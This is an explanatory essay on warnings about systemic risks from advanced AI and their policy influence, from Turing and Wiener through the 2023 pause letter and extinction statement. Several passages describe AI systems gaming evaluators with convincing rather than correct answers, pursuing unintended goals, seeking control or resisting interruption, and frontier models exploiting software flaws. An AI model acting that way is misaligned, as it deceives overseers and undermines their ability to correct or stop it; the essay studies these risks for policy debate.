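# Expert and government warnings about systemic risks from advanced AI, and their effect on policy priorities

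## What the warnings are about and how their influence can be traced

Warnings about systemic risks from advanced AI are public statements that the technology could harm whole societies, markets or infrastructures as well as the people who use it. Researchers, company heads, scientific panels, central banks and national leaders have issued them since 2015, and far more often since 2023. Some want governments to fund research or to test models before release. Others want red lines, which are bans on particular uses or behaviours of AI, or pacing, which means slowing the development of more capable systems so that safeguards can keep up. Whether a warning changed what governments and companies did is a separate question from whether it was right, and it is hard to answer, partly because people who use the same words often have different dangers in mind.

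### The technology and the feared failures

General-purpose AI means models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess. The large language models behind chatbots are an example. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, so the term applies to different models as newer ones are developed. Superintelligence means AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly all fields.

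Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes two ways it can arise. First, developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at getting them right. Second, a system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

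Loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, they say, the system needs capabilities that could undermine control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity, such as access to cloud computing or a power grid. The tendency could come from misalignment, or from a person who instructs the system to escape oversight. They judged a year ago, on evidence published before December 2025, that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities. Bank of England officials wrote in the November edition of the *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to align and control AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), individually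 and in groups.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. The worry is mostly that if each generation of models speeds up work on the next, people will have less time to find out what has gone wrong with the current one.

### Four meanings of "systemic risk"

Bengio and colleagues say systemic risks arise from how AI changes human behaviour, organisations or the structure of society, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". Their chapter on these risks covers two, the effects on the labour market and on human autonomy (people's capacity to form and act on their own beliefs and goals). They classify cyberattacks as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction.

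EU lawmakers define systemic risk in almost the opposite way. The AI Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describe it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights, and be able to spread at scale. Analysts at CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, list four such risks that developers must always assess under the Act's accompanying code of practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Bengio and colleagues classify none of the four as systemic risks. The code allows for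 other risks, so a developer might still assess a threat to autonomy, but an official who assumes "systemic risk" refers to the same thing in both documents will misunderstand them.

A third group of researchers warns about the slow weakening of institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Workers receive around 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge lose to firms that do not, wages stop being the main way money reaches households, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse, since companies that profit from automation can spend the money on shaping policy and opinion. This could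 happen without any AI system rebelling, and aligning each system with its own developer's wishes would not be enough to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in extinction and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related version, in which smaller disruptions accumulate and weaken a society's resilience until one critical event sets off a catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. The objection has some merit. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario does not require a sudden leap in capabilities, but it does require machines to become more competitive than people in almost every role, and a long stall would leave that process incomplete.

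Financial regulators define systemic risk more narrowly, and their definition does not require AI to be involved. Central Banking's *Multilaterals define systemic importance* traces their usual definition to a report that the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board wrote for the G20 group of large economies. The full wording, reproduced in the International Association of Deposit Insurers' *Systemic Risk* entry, describes a risk of disruption to financial services that stems from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the real economy.

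In November 2026, the Bank of England warned that the financing of AI had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another. In circular deals, AI companies invest in or lend to firms that promise them future revenue in return. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, on the IMF's blog, estimate that 14 of these deals since 2023 involve about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, against $1.4 trillion in revenue commitments. If a company that receives this funding gets into trouble, its backers must cut their revenue forecasts and write down their stakes, and the debt in the deals loses value too. Ordinary bond investors are also exposed. According to Morningstar's Dow Jones report, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses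 Threat* (2026), the Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's figure and around 8% of all issuance by investment-grade companies. The Bank also found that spillovers between markets had so far been limited and that the UK financial system had held up.

This warning comes true if AI disappoints its investors, whereas warnings about loss of control assume that AI keeps getting better. A finance ministry can reasonably take both seriously, but a single count of "AI warnings" would hide the fact that developments that reduce one risk may increase the other.

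A single event can be classified either way. Suppose criminals use a frontier model to find a flaw in cloud software that dozens of banks share, and payments stop for several days.

| Whose meaning | Is the attack systemic? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | No | Someone used AI to cause harm on purpose, which is malicious use |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if it took capabilities at the level of the most advanced models | Cyber offence is on the code's list, and the harm spreads at scale |
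| Kulveit and colleagues | No | Cyberattacks are their example of the sudden misuse they set aside; in the accumulating version, the attack could be one disruption among many or the final trigger |
| Financial regulators | Yes, if the stoppage seriously hurts the wider economy | Damage to shared infrastructure disrupts financial services |

The regulators' answer would change if the example involved hospitals instead of banks, though the EU's might well stay the same. If the criminals found the flaw by hand, the EU's answer would change instead.

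Financial officials already treat systemic cyber risk to banks as a current threat. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reported that Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, called for preparation for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" in an August 2026 letter to G20 ministers. The risk is systemic in Bailey's sense because customers would have no other bank to turn to if all of them failed at once. Yong (2026), in *When machines attack*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, explains that the danger has grown because frontier models can find critical flaws, write the code to exploit them and run multi-step operations on their own, so an attacker needs less skill, time and money. Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws sooner.

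### Letters, assessments and declarations

An open letter takes little time or money to produce and can include any demand. A long list of well-known signatories can put its subject in the news within a day. But readers can learn little from a signature about why someone signed or how strongly they hold the view, and no government or company has to reply.

A scientific assessment is slower and more careful. Government leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England mandated the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the 2026 edition. A panel like this can sort strong evidence from weak and show where specialists disagree, but the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Its findings also become outdated quickly, as the judgement on loss of control shows.

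A leaders' declaration commits governments, at least politically, to a shared description of the problem, and it can start further work, as the Bletchley summit did. But such a declaration has to be broad. The Bletchley Declaration stresses particular safety risks at the frontier of AI and also recognises effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. Because it covers nearly everyone's concerns, it is a poor guide to which concern came first.

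The Bank of England's warnings fit none of these types very well. According to the Bank's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, its Financial Policy Committee is responsible for identifying systemic risks to the UK financial system and acting to reduce them. Most others who warn about AI have to persuade somebody else to act.

### What it means to put one risk first

Risk prioritisation means deciding which risks get attention, money and rules first, usually by weighing likelihood against severity. EU lawmakers define risk as a combination of the two, as do Bengio and colleagues. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A 1-in-10 chance of losing $10 billion and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 trillion both give an expected loss of $1 billion, but few finance ministers would treat them alike, because a country can recover from the first loss and perhaps not from the second.

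The calculation also needs a probability, and experts do not agree on one for the gravest AI risks. Some of the experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite consider loss of control implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. Because the potential harm is so severe, the ranking depends almost entirely on a likelihood that nobody can estimate from past events. Policymakers then face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. They can act early on weak evidence and perhaps entrench rules that do not work, or wait for strong evidence that may come too late.

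Even a clear ranking of priorities may show up in speeches but not in budgets or laws. A minister can praise a warning without spending anything, so money is a harder test than attention, though the sums need a comparison. Bengio and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, awarded grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems. OpenAI committed $50 million to AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, pledged $25 billion, but to a range of causes of which resilience to AI was only one. Private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024, and the Stargate data-centre project involves pledges of $500 billion over four years. Spending on safety can therefore rise every year while its share of total AI spending falls. Legal duties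 need to be assessed separately, because a law may cost the state very little and still force companies to spend a great deal.

### Tracing a warning's influence

Political scientists have a name for experts who shape policy through what they know. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it, who also share beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. The scientists and strategists behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty are a standard example. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied the idea to AI researchers, using five conditions under which such a community tends to persuade:

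- The issue is uncertain and politically prominent.
- The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them.
- The field offers respected data, and the experts' goals fit existing institutions.
- They step in early, or while the work is still technical.
- They are credible, and more united than their opponents.

Belfield thought all five conditions broadly held in 2020. Access was certainly good. A group of 52 experts from universities, civil society and industry was advising the European Commission, and a commissioner had strongly indicated that future AI rules would build on its work. Belfield worked at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk and was writing partly about colleagues, so the assessment may be generous. Belfield did caution that the opportunity for influence might be shrinking as the subject became less new and more political. Unity looks like the weakest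 condition today, given how far experts disagree about loss of control.

Favourable conditions do not prove that a particular warning worked. For that, each case needs five questions:

1. Did action follow the warning, soon enough to be a response to it?
2. Did officials cite the warning or repeat its wording? Shared phrases count for more than a shared theme, though both sides may have borrowed from a third source.
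3. Did the people behind the warning advise on the policy or help draft it?
4. Did the action bind anyone or cost money?
5. What else could explain it, such as a security breach, an election, commercial interest or rivalry with another country?

Belfield's cases include a July 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, which some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed. The letter cannot have started the talks on such weapons under a UN arms convention, because states had already agreed in late 2013 to take up the subject. Belfield makes a stronger case that quieter work by members of the same community had an influence. They helped arms-control groups take up the issue and spoke privately with diplomats. There was still no ban on these weapons by 2020.

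The timing fits much better at Google. News of the company's work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme, came out in March 2018. In April about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Google made a real commercial decision soon after a specific demand. The fifth question still complicates the case, because the signatories were staff in an industry where AI specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year and were hard to replace. Google may have found the argument convincing, or it may have feared losing the people who made it, which would not have been a risk if outsiders had written the same letter.

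## Warnings before ChatGPT, 1951 to 2022

Mathematicians who knew the early computers well first raised the fear that machines could escape human control, some sixty years before the first open letters about it. They were more interested in the argument than in policy.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work helped found computer science, said he expected machines to overtake people fairly quickly once they could think, because they would not die and could sharpen their abilities by talking to one another. He said people should therefore expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*. He did not explain how this would happen or why the machines would want it.

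In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained how machines could be dangerous without being hostile. He rejected the view that a machine can do only what its makers put into it, noting that programs that learned to play checkers already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He warned that such machines also work faster than people can follow, so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

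Speed matters because machines take instructions literally. If a bottle factory's program maximises output, the owner may go bankrupt making bottles that do not sell. A machine that learns strategy from war games could win on points while sacrificing the country's survival, if the rules of the game did not reflect what the country wanted. Wiener concluded that if people cannot intervene in time, they had better check beforehand that the goal they give the machine is the one they want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". This mismatch is close to what researchers now call misalignment. Wiener asked fellow scientists to think hard about where new powers might lead and to stop assuming that faster is better.

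I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, gave an early statement of recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

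Irving John Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in a book extract on Bookmate). He still wanted it built soon, claiming that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine" (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

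### A sceptical panel, 2008 to 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the field's long-term future. According to AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs* page, the panel's task was to sort "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties, and its members included Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni and Barbara Grosz. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the safety of genetic engineering in 1975.

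*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" among panelists about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. One subgroup suggested a campaign to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. But panelists did want more research on how to check the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a proper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was. Another subgroup worried that criminals and hostile governments might use AI in malicious software. Its members knew of no such case but recommended starting defensive research before one appeared.

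Horvitz and Selman contrasted their situation with that of the biologists, who had paused some experiments because their field was moving so fast. AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. That may have been part of the reason for the panel's calm, but progress soon sped up. The best system's error rate on a popular image-recognition test fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, according to the US National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

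### The research letter and the Asilomar principles

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter on research priorities for AI that came out of a conference in Puerto Rico. The signatories asked for research on how to "reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls" and attached an agenda for that research, but did not ask for any law. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk signed, and so did Horvitz and Selman, the chairs of the sceptical panel. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* page now shows 11,251 signatures. The request was mild enough for people who doubted an intelligence explosion to support it, so the total doesn't measure how many signatories feared a catastrophe.

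Two years later the institute held another conference, at Asilomar, where participants drew up 23 principles. Most concern research culture and ethics, such as sharing AI's benefits widely. A few go further and call for avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons, planning for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact, and placing strict controls on AI systems that improve themselves. The institute counts 5,720 signatures, several thousand of them from AI researchers, according to Belfield. Other groups followed with over a dozen sets of their own principles. California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in a nonbinding resolution in 2018.

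### What Washington and London did

US officials heard these warnings and decided not to act on the most extreme ones. In 2016 the White House held a workshop on AI safety and control and invited public comments, receiving 161. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, collected some of them in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford proposed four research topics, including how to stop a system from resisting interruption. AAAI wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence, but it said the government should fund a discipline of AI safety engineering and consider limiting the speed of automated decisions in some settings. The US Chamber of Commerce thought people feared rogue AI because they misunderstood the technology.

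The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, published its conclusions that October. Its technology committee noted "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders" about machines beyond human control. It judged that long-term concerns about super-intelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should adopt almost the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The committee argued that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to tackle existing problems of security, privacy and safety, while funding some research on the longer term.

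This argument has merit, because officials do not need to settle who is right if both sides would take the same first steps. However, it only works if there is plenty of time. The committee thought general AI, meaning AI as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away. But its report cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. People who expect such systems soon might want mandatory testing or slower development, which people who think they are a century away have little reason to accept.

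MIRI still called the result "very promising", mainly because of the recommendation on long-term research. President Obama took much the same position as the committee in an interview with *Wired*. He told the national security team to worry more about near-term dangers, but saw "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching. The White House followed up with the report *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016).

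Five years later, British ministers went a little further, writing in the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) that they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the changes it could bring. The wording suggests that officials had been reading the warnings. The strategy links to a 2016 magazine article, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had signed the 2015 research letter.

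Ministers still put existing systems first, as the Americans had, and promised "the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world". They also gave officials two tasks. The Office for AI was to coordinate the assessment of long-term risks across government, and officials were to work with defence, national security and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks, though the strategy scheduled this second task for the following 12 months "and beyond". The list of actions attaches no money or legal duty to either task. Still, British officials had been assigned the subject about 18 months before the pause letter of March 2023.

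### Autonomous weapons, 2015 to 2026

The July 2015 letter on autonomous weapons was much more specific. Its signatories, again including Hawking and Musk, wanted a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. They expected such weapons to be feasible "within years, not decades" and compared them in importance to gunpowder and nuclear arms. The Future of Life Institute now counts 34,378 signatures on the letter.

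Governments were already discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* page records informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, followed by a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The campaigners kept pressing governments with a letter from AI and robotics companies in 2017, a pledge in 2018 that no machine should decide to take a human life, and a statement at the UN talks in August 2018.

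Progress was very slow. In 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, the experts' task was to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature. After more than a decade of meetings, they still had no mandate to decide whether they were writing a treaty or guidelines. *Will states take the next step in 2026?*, by Stop Killer Robots, the coalition campaigning for a treaty, counted 46 countries in November 2025 that considered the existing text good enough to start negotiating.

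The convention's rules made delay easy. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter from disarmament campaigners, also describes states preventing substantial debate by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure, keeping observers out and insisting that meetings stay informal.

The countries that used these rules had military reasons to do so. In the 2016 report, the National Science and Technology Council wrote that the United States had built autonomy into some weapons for decades, allowing greater precision and "safer, more humane military operations". It acknowledged that moving away from direct human control carried risks and raised legal and ethical questions, but its answer was to ensure that US forces followed existing humanitarian law. On that view, a new treaty would add little, and a broad ban could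 outlaw weapons that spare civilians.

The US and Russia both opposed binding rules on AI weapons, though campaigners blame Russia for most of the obstruction. Both countries want fewer limits on developing these weapons, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons also lacked the figures on deaths and injuries that had helped opponents of landmines. Belfield pointed out in 2020 that nobody could produce such figures until armies deployed the weapons. By then the weapons may be harder to get rid of, which is another example of the evidence dilemma.

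The consensus rule and the shortage of casualties cannot be the whole explanation, because members of the same convention banned blinding laser weapons before their use became widespread, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes. Military value probably explains the difference. A blinding laser is one type of weapon, which armies could give up without losing much. Autonomy is a feature that engineers can add to drones, missiles and ships, and the states best at adding it would lose the most from a ban. It is also harder to decide where a ban should begin, since some weapons with a degree of autonomy have been in service for decades.

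International tension made a binding agreement harder to reach. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in March 2026 that In den Bosch, the chair of the experts' group, expected countries to miss UN Secretary-General António Guterres's deadline of that year. Some European governments that had once accepted a ban on landmines had recently withdrawn from it because of threats from Russia.

The convention's 128 members met in Geneva for a review conference in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the US, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report. After five days of talks, the members agreed early on 21 November "to launch the elaboration of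 an international instrument" over the next two years. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", so delegates settled on "elaborate". They left open whether the instrument would be binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though she admitted that one could take a more pessimistic view. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities". Tegmark has the better case if judged by the 2015 letter's demand, because eleven years later there is no ban and the members have not promised one. Thoni expects the new talks to work out which weapons humanitarian law already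 forbids and which ones states could only regulate, which is much less than the signatories wanted.

The letter's forecast of autonomous weapons has held up better than the campaign against them. Armed drones that can strike targets on their own have already appeared in a few conflict zones, though not yet in large numbers, according to activists cited by ABC News. The letter and the lobbying around it helped keep the subject on the diplomatic agenda but could not change what the major military powers saw as their interests.

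In den Bosch warned in March that, without an agreement, some countries might write a separate treaty outside the convention. This would let supporters of a ban avoid the veto, as opponents of landmines and cluster munitions did, but the treaty would not bind the US or Russia unless they joined.

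## The pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could write essays, explain contracts and produce working code on request. A stronger model, GPT-4, followed on 14 March 2023. Within the next eleven weeks, campaigners and researchers issued two warnings about where the technology was heading. The first, a letter from the Future of Life Institute, made a precise demand, which the leading AI companies rejected. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the second, a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that made no demand. By September the president of the European Commission had read the statement out in the European Parliament.

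### A request to stop for six months

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Companies could have kept selling their existing products, because the pause covered only training, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange one quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium".

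The signatories argued that the labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control. They feared propaganda, lost jobs and machines that might one day replace people, and they did not think "unelected tech leaders" should decide whether to take such risks. They also cited OpenAI's own statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and said that point had already come.

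During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety rules that would make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Courts use that standard for criminal convictions, and it is very hard to meet for software whose makers cannot explain how it works. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI-generated material, certification, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. The institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that all this would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

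Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) listed Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, head of Stability AI, among the early names. By the end of March the institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signatories, and the letter now has 31,810 signatures. The early list was unreliable because somebody shared the letter online before its planned launch and people added false names. Staff then checked the most prominent signatures.

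### Why no laboratory paused

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the letter at an event in April. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*, he said an earlier version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said, calling the letter "sort of silly" in that respect. By this account, OpenAI was already doing what the signatories asked and had not changed its plans. But it was still adding to GPT-4 and had just released a plug-in that let the model browse the internet. Altman said such work raised safety issues that the letter "totally left out".

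Altman also complained, with some justification, that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The signatories gave no way to measure how powerful a system was. The institute later suggested using the total computation used in training, which most researchers accept as a rough guide. But OpenAI had declined to publish that figure for GPT-4, citing competition and safety, so outsiders could hardly have verified that a rival's model stayed below it.

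The limit would also have favored OpenAI over Google, which could have trained a model to match GPT-4 but not to surpass it. The institute believed that the labs would welcome a pause and that a joint public promise would ease the pressure on each of them. The labs made no such promise. Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all rejected the idea, according to an Associated Press report on Cheddar, and no government imposed the moratorium that the signatories had requested as a fallback.

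Many people objected that China would carry on regardless. The institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That answer is reasonable for a pause that ends after six months, but less convincing for one that lasts until regulators, auditors and liability laws are in place, which the institute had conceded would take longer than six months.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that September that he had never expected an immediate pause, in an interview titled *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). He said his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and he was "overwhelmed" by how well that had worked, citing Senate hearings and a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. His account is partly hindsight, since in March the institute had called a pause by the competing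 companies its "central hope", although it had also written about channelling political will.

Tegmark's evidence is also hard to separate from the effect of ChatGPT itself, which senators and voters could try themselves. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, responded more directly. According to the institute, UNESCO used the letter to press its member states to move faster on AI ethics principles they had already adopted.

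### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton had not signed the pause letter. He is a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the technique behind today's language models. He had worked half-time at Google since 2013 and left at the end of April 2023. He said on Twitter that he had left "so that I could talk about the dangers of AI" without having to consider the effect on Google, and that the company had "acted very responsibly" (Narayan, 2023, *Google AI pioneer says he quit to speak freely about technology's 'dangers'*).

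His later accounts were less dramatic. He told Lazarus, in *The Spectator*, that his reasons were "complicated" and that he was finding technical work harder at 75. A year later, in an oral history interview (Galanos and Hinton, 2024), he said he had left "because I was old" and had used the opportunity to warn people. He concentrated on the existential threat because people already recognised the other dangers and many were calling this one science fiction. The familiar story that he resigned to speak out is therefore only partly right. It matters more that he could now criticise the whole industry without an employer to protect, and that he was questioning the value of his own life's work.

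Hinton had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further off, but he changed his mind after comparing how brains and computers learn. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* describes the argument Hinton made at a conference in May. He argued that language models have far fewer connections than a human brain but know perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person. Many copies of a model can run at once and immediately share what each one learns, while a person who has learned quantum mechanics needs a long time to teach it to somebody else.

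Hinton then turned to loss of control. He said that sooner or later someone would let these systems set their own subgoals, meaning intermediate steps towards whatever goal people have given them. Having more control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system would be likely to seek it. The system would not need a body, because it could persuade people to act for it. The two parts of Hinton's argument deserve different degrees of confidence, because his comparison of learning rested on things anyone could observe in 2023, while his prediction about control rested on reasoning about systems that did not yet exist.

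Hinton had no remedy to offer and could only sign a warning that did not ask anyone to stop. He told CNN that he had not signed the March letter because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't" (quoted in Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*).

### Twenty-two words

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". Apart from a short preamble, the statement contains nothing else.

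The wording of the extinction statement leaves a lot of room for disagreement among signatories. "Mitigating" a risk means reducing it by any amount. Someone could sign whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%. The words "from AI" cover both a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus and a system that escapes human control. "A global priority" need not be the highest one. The statement also gives no date and does not name anyone who should act.

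The statement's comparison of AI to pandemics and nuclear war implies that companies cannot be left to deal with AI alone, since governments already accept responsibility for preventing the other two and fund agencies and negotiate treaties to do so. However, pandemics recur and two cities have suffered nuclear attacks, whereas the case for extinction from AI was a forecast. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, acknowledged that nobody was blaming existing chatbots for this kind of danger. He compared the signatories to nuclear scientists who urged caution in the 1930s, before anyone had built a bomb. That comparison is slightly generous to AI researchers, because by 1939 physicists could calculate roughly how much energy a splitting atom releases, and nobody has an equivalent calculation for superintelligence.

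Hendrycks kept the statement short because, as he told Meyer (2023) in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, readers of longer statements can miss the main message and "people might object to small details". He also wanted to include scientists who disagreed about which risks were most likely and what to do about them. According to the preamble, the statement was also meant to create "common knowledge" that many experts were worried, meaning that each of them would know the others were worried too. David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped to promote the statement, said that colleagues used to mock him for such concerns. Researchers in that position had much less reason to fear ridicule once Hinton and Bengio had signed.

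More than 300 people initially signed the extinction statement, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Microsoft's chief technology officer. Eric Horvitz also signed, 14 years after he co-chaired the panel that had reported overall scepticism about large-scale loss of control. Professors from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed alongside a US congressman and Taiwan's digital minister. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben said he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it would act on this one in time.

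Musk and Wozniak did not sign this time. The center pointed out in its press release that no one from Meta had signed either. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted the absence of LeCun, who worked at Meta and was the only one of the three Turing Award winners not to sign. He had long dismissed such fears in public.

### A specific demand or a broad coalition

Altman had quibbled with the details of the March letter, as Hendrycks feared people would with a longer text. The May statement gave him no details to quibble with and committed him to nothing. Meyer thought this was "no doubt a big draw" for Altman and Amodei, because the statement made their technology sound powerful without restricting what they could do with it. That may well be true of some signatories, but not of Hinton, who had left the industry and rejected the March letter because he thought its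 remedy would not work. A vague text attracts both people who want to avoid a commitment and people who are sincerely worried but cannot agree on a solution.

The March letter's request was specific enough that anyone can check whether it was met, and the labs did not pause. It is much harder to judge whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI has become a global priority, so the May statement can never clearly fail. The March letter also covered more risks, including propaganda, unemployment and loss of control, while the May statement covered only extinction.

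Far fewer people signed the extinction statement than the pause letter, but unusually, they included both competing AI developers and their critics. Politicians could no longer assume that only outsiders and science-fiction readers worried about extinction, and they could quote the statement without having to defend a particular policy.

### From company heads to heads of government

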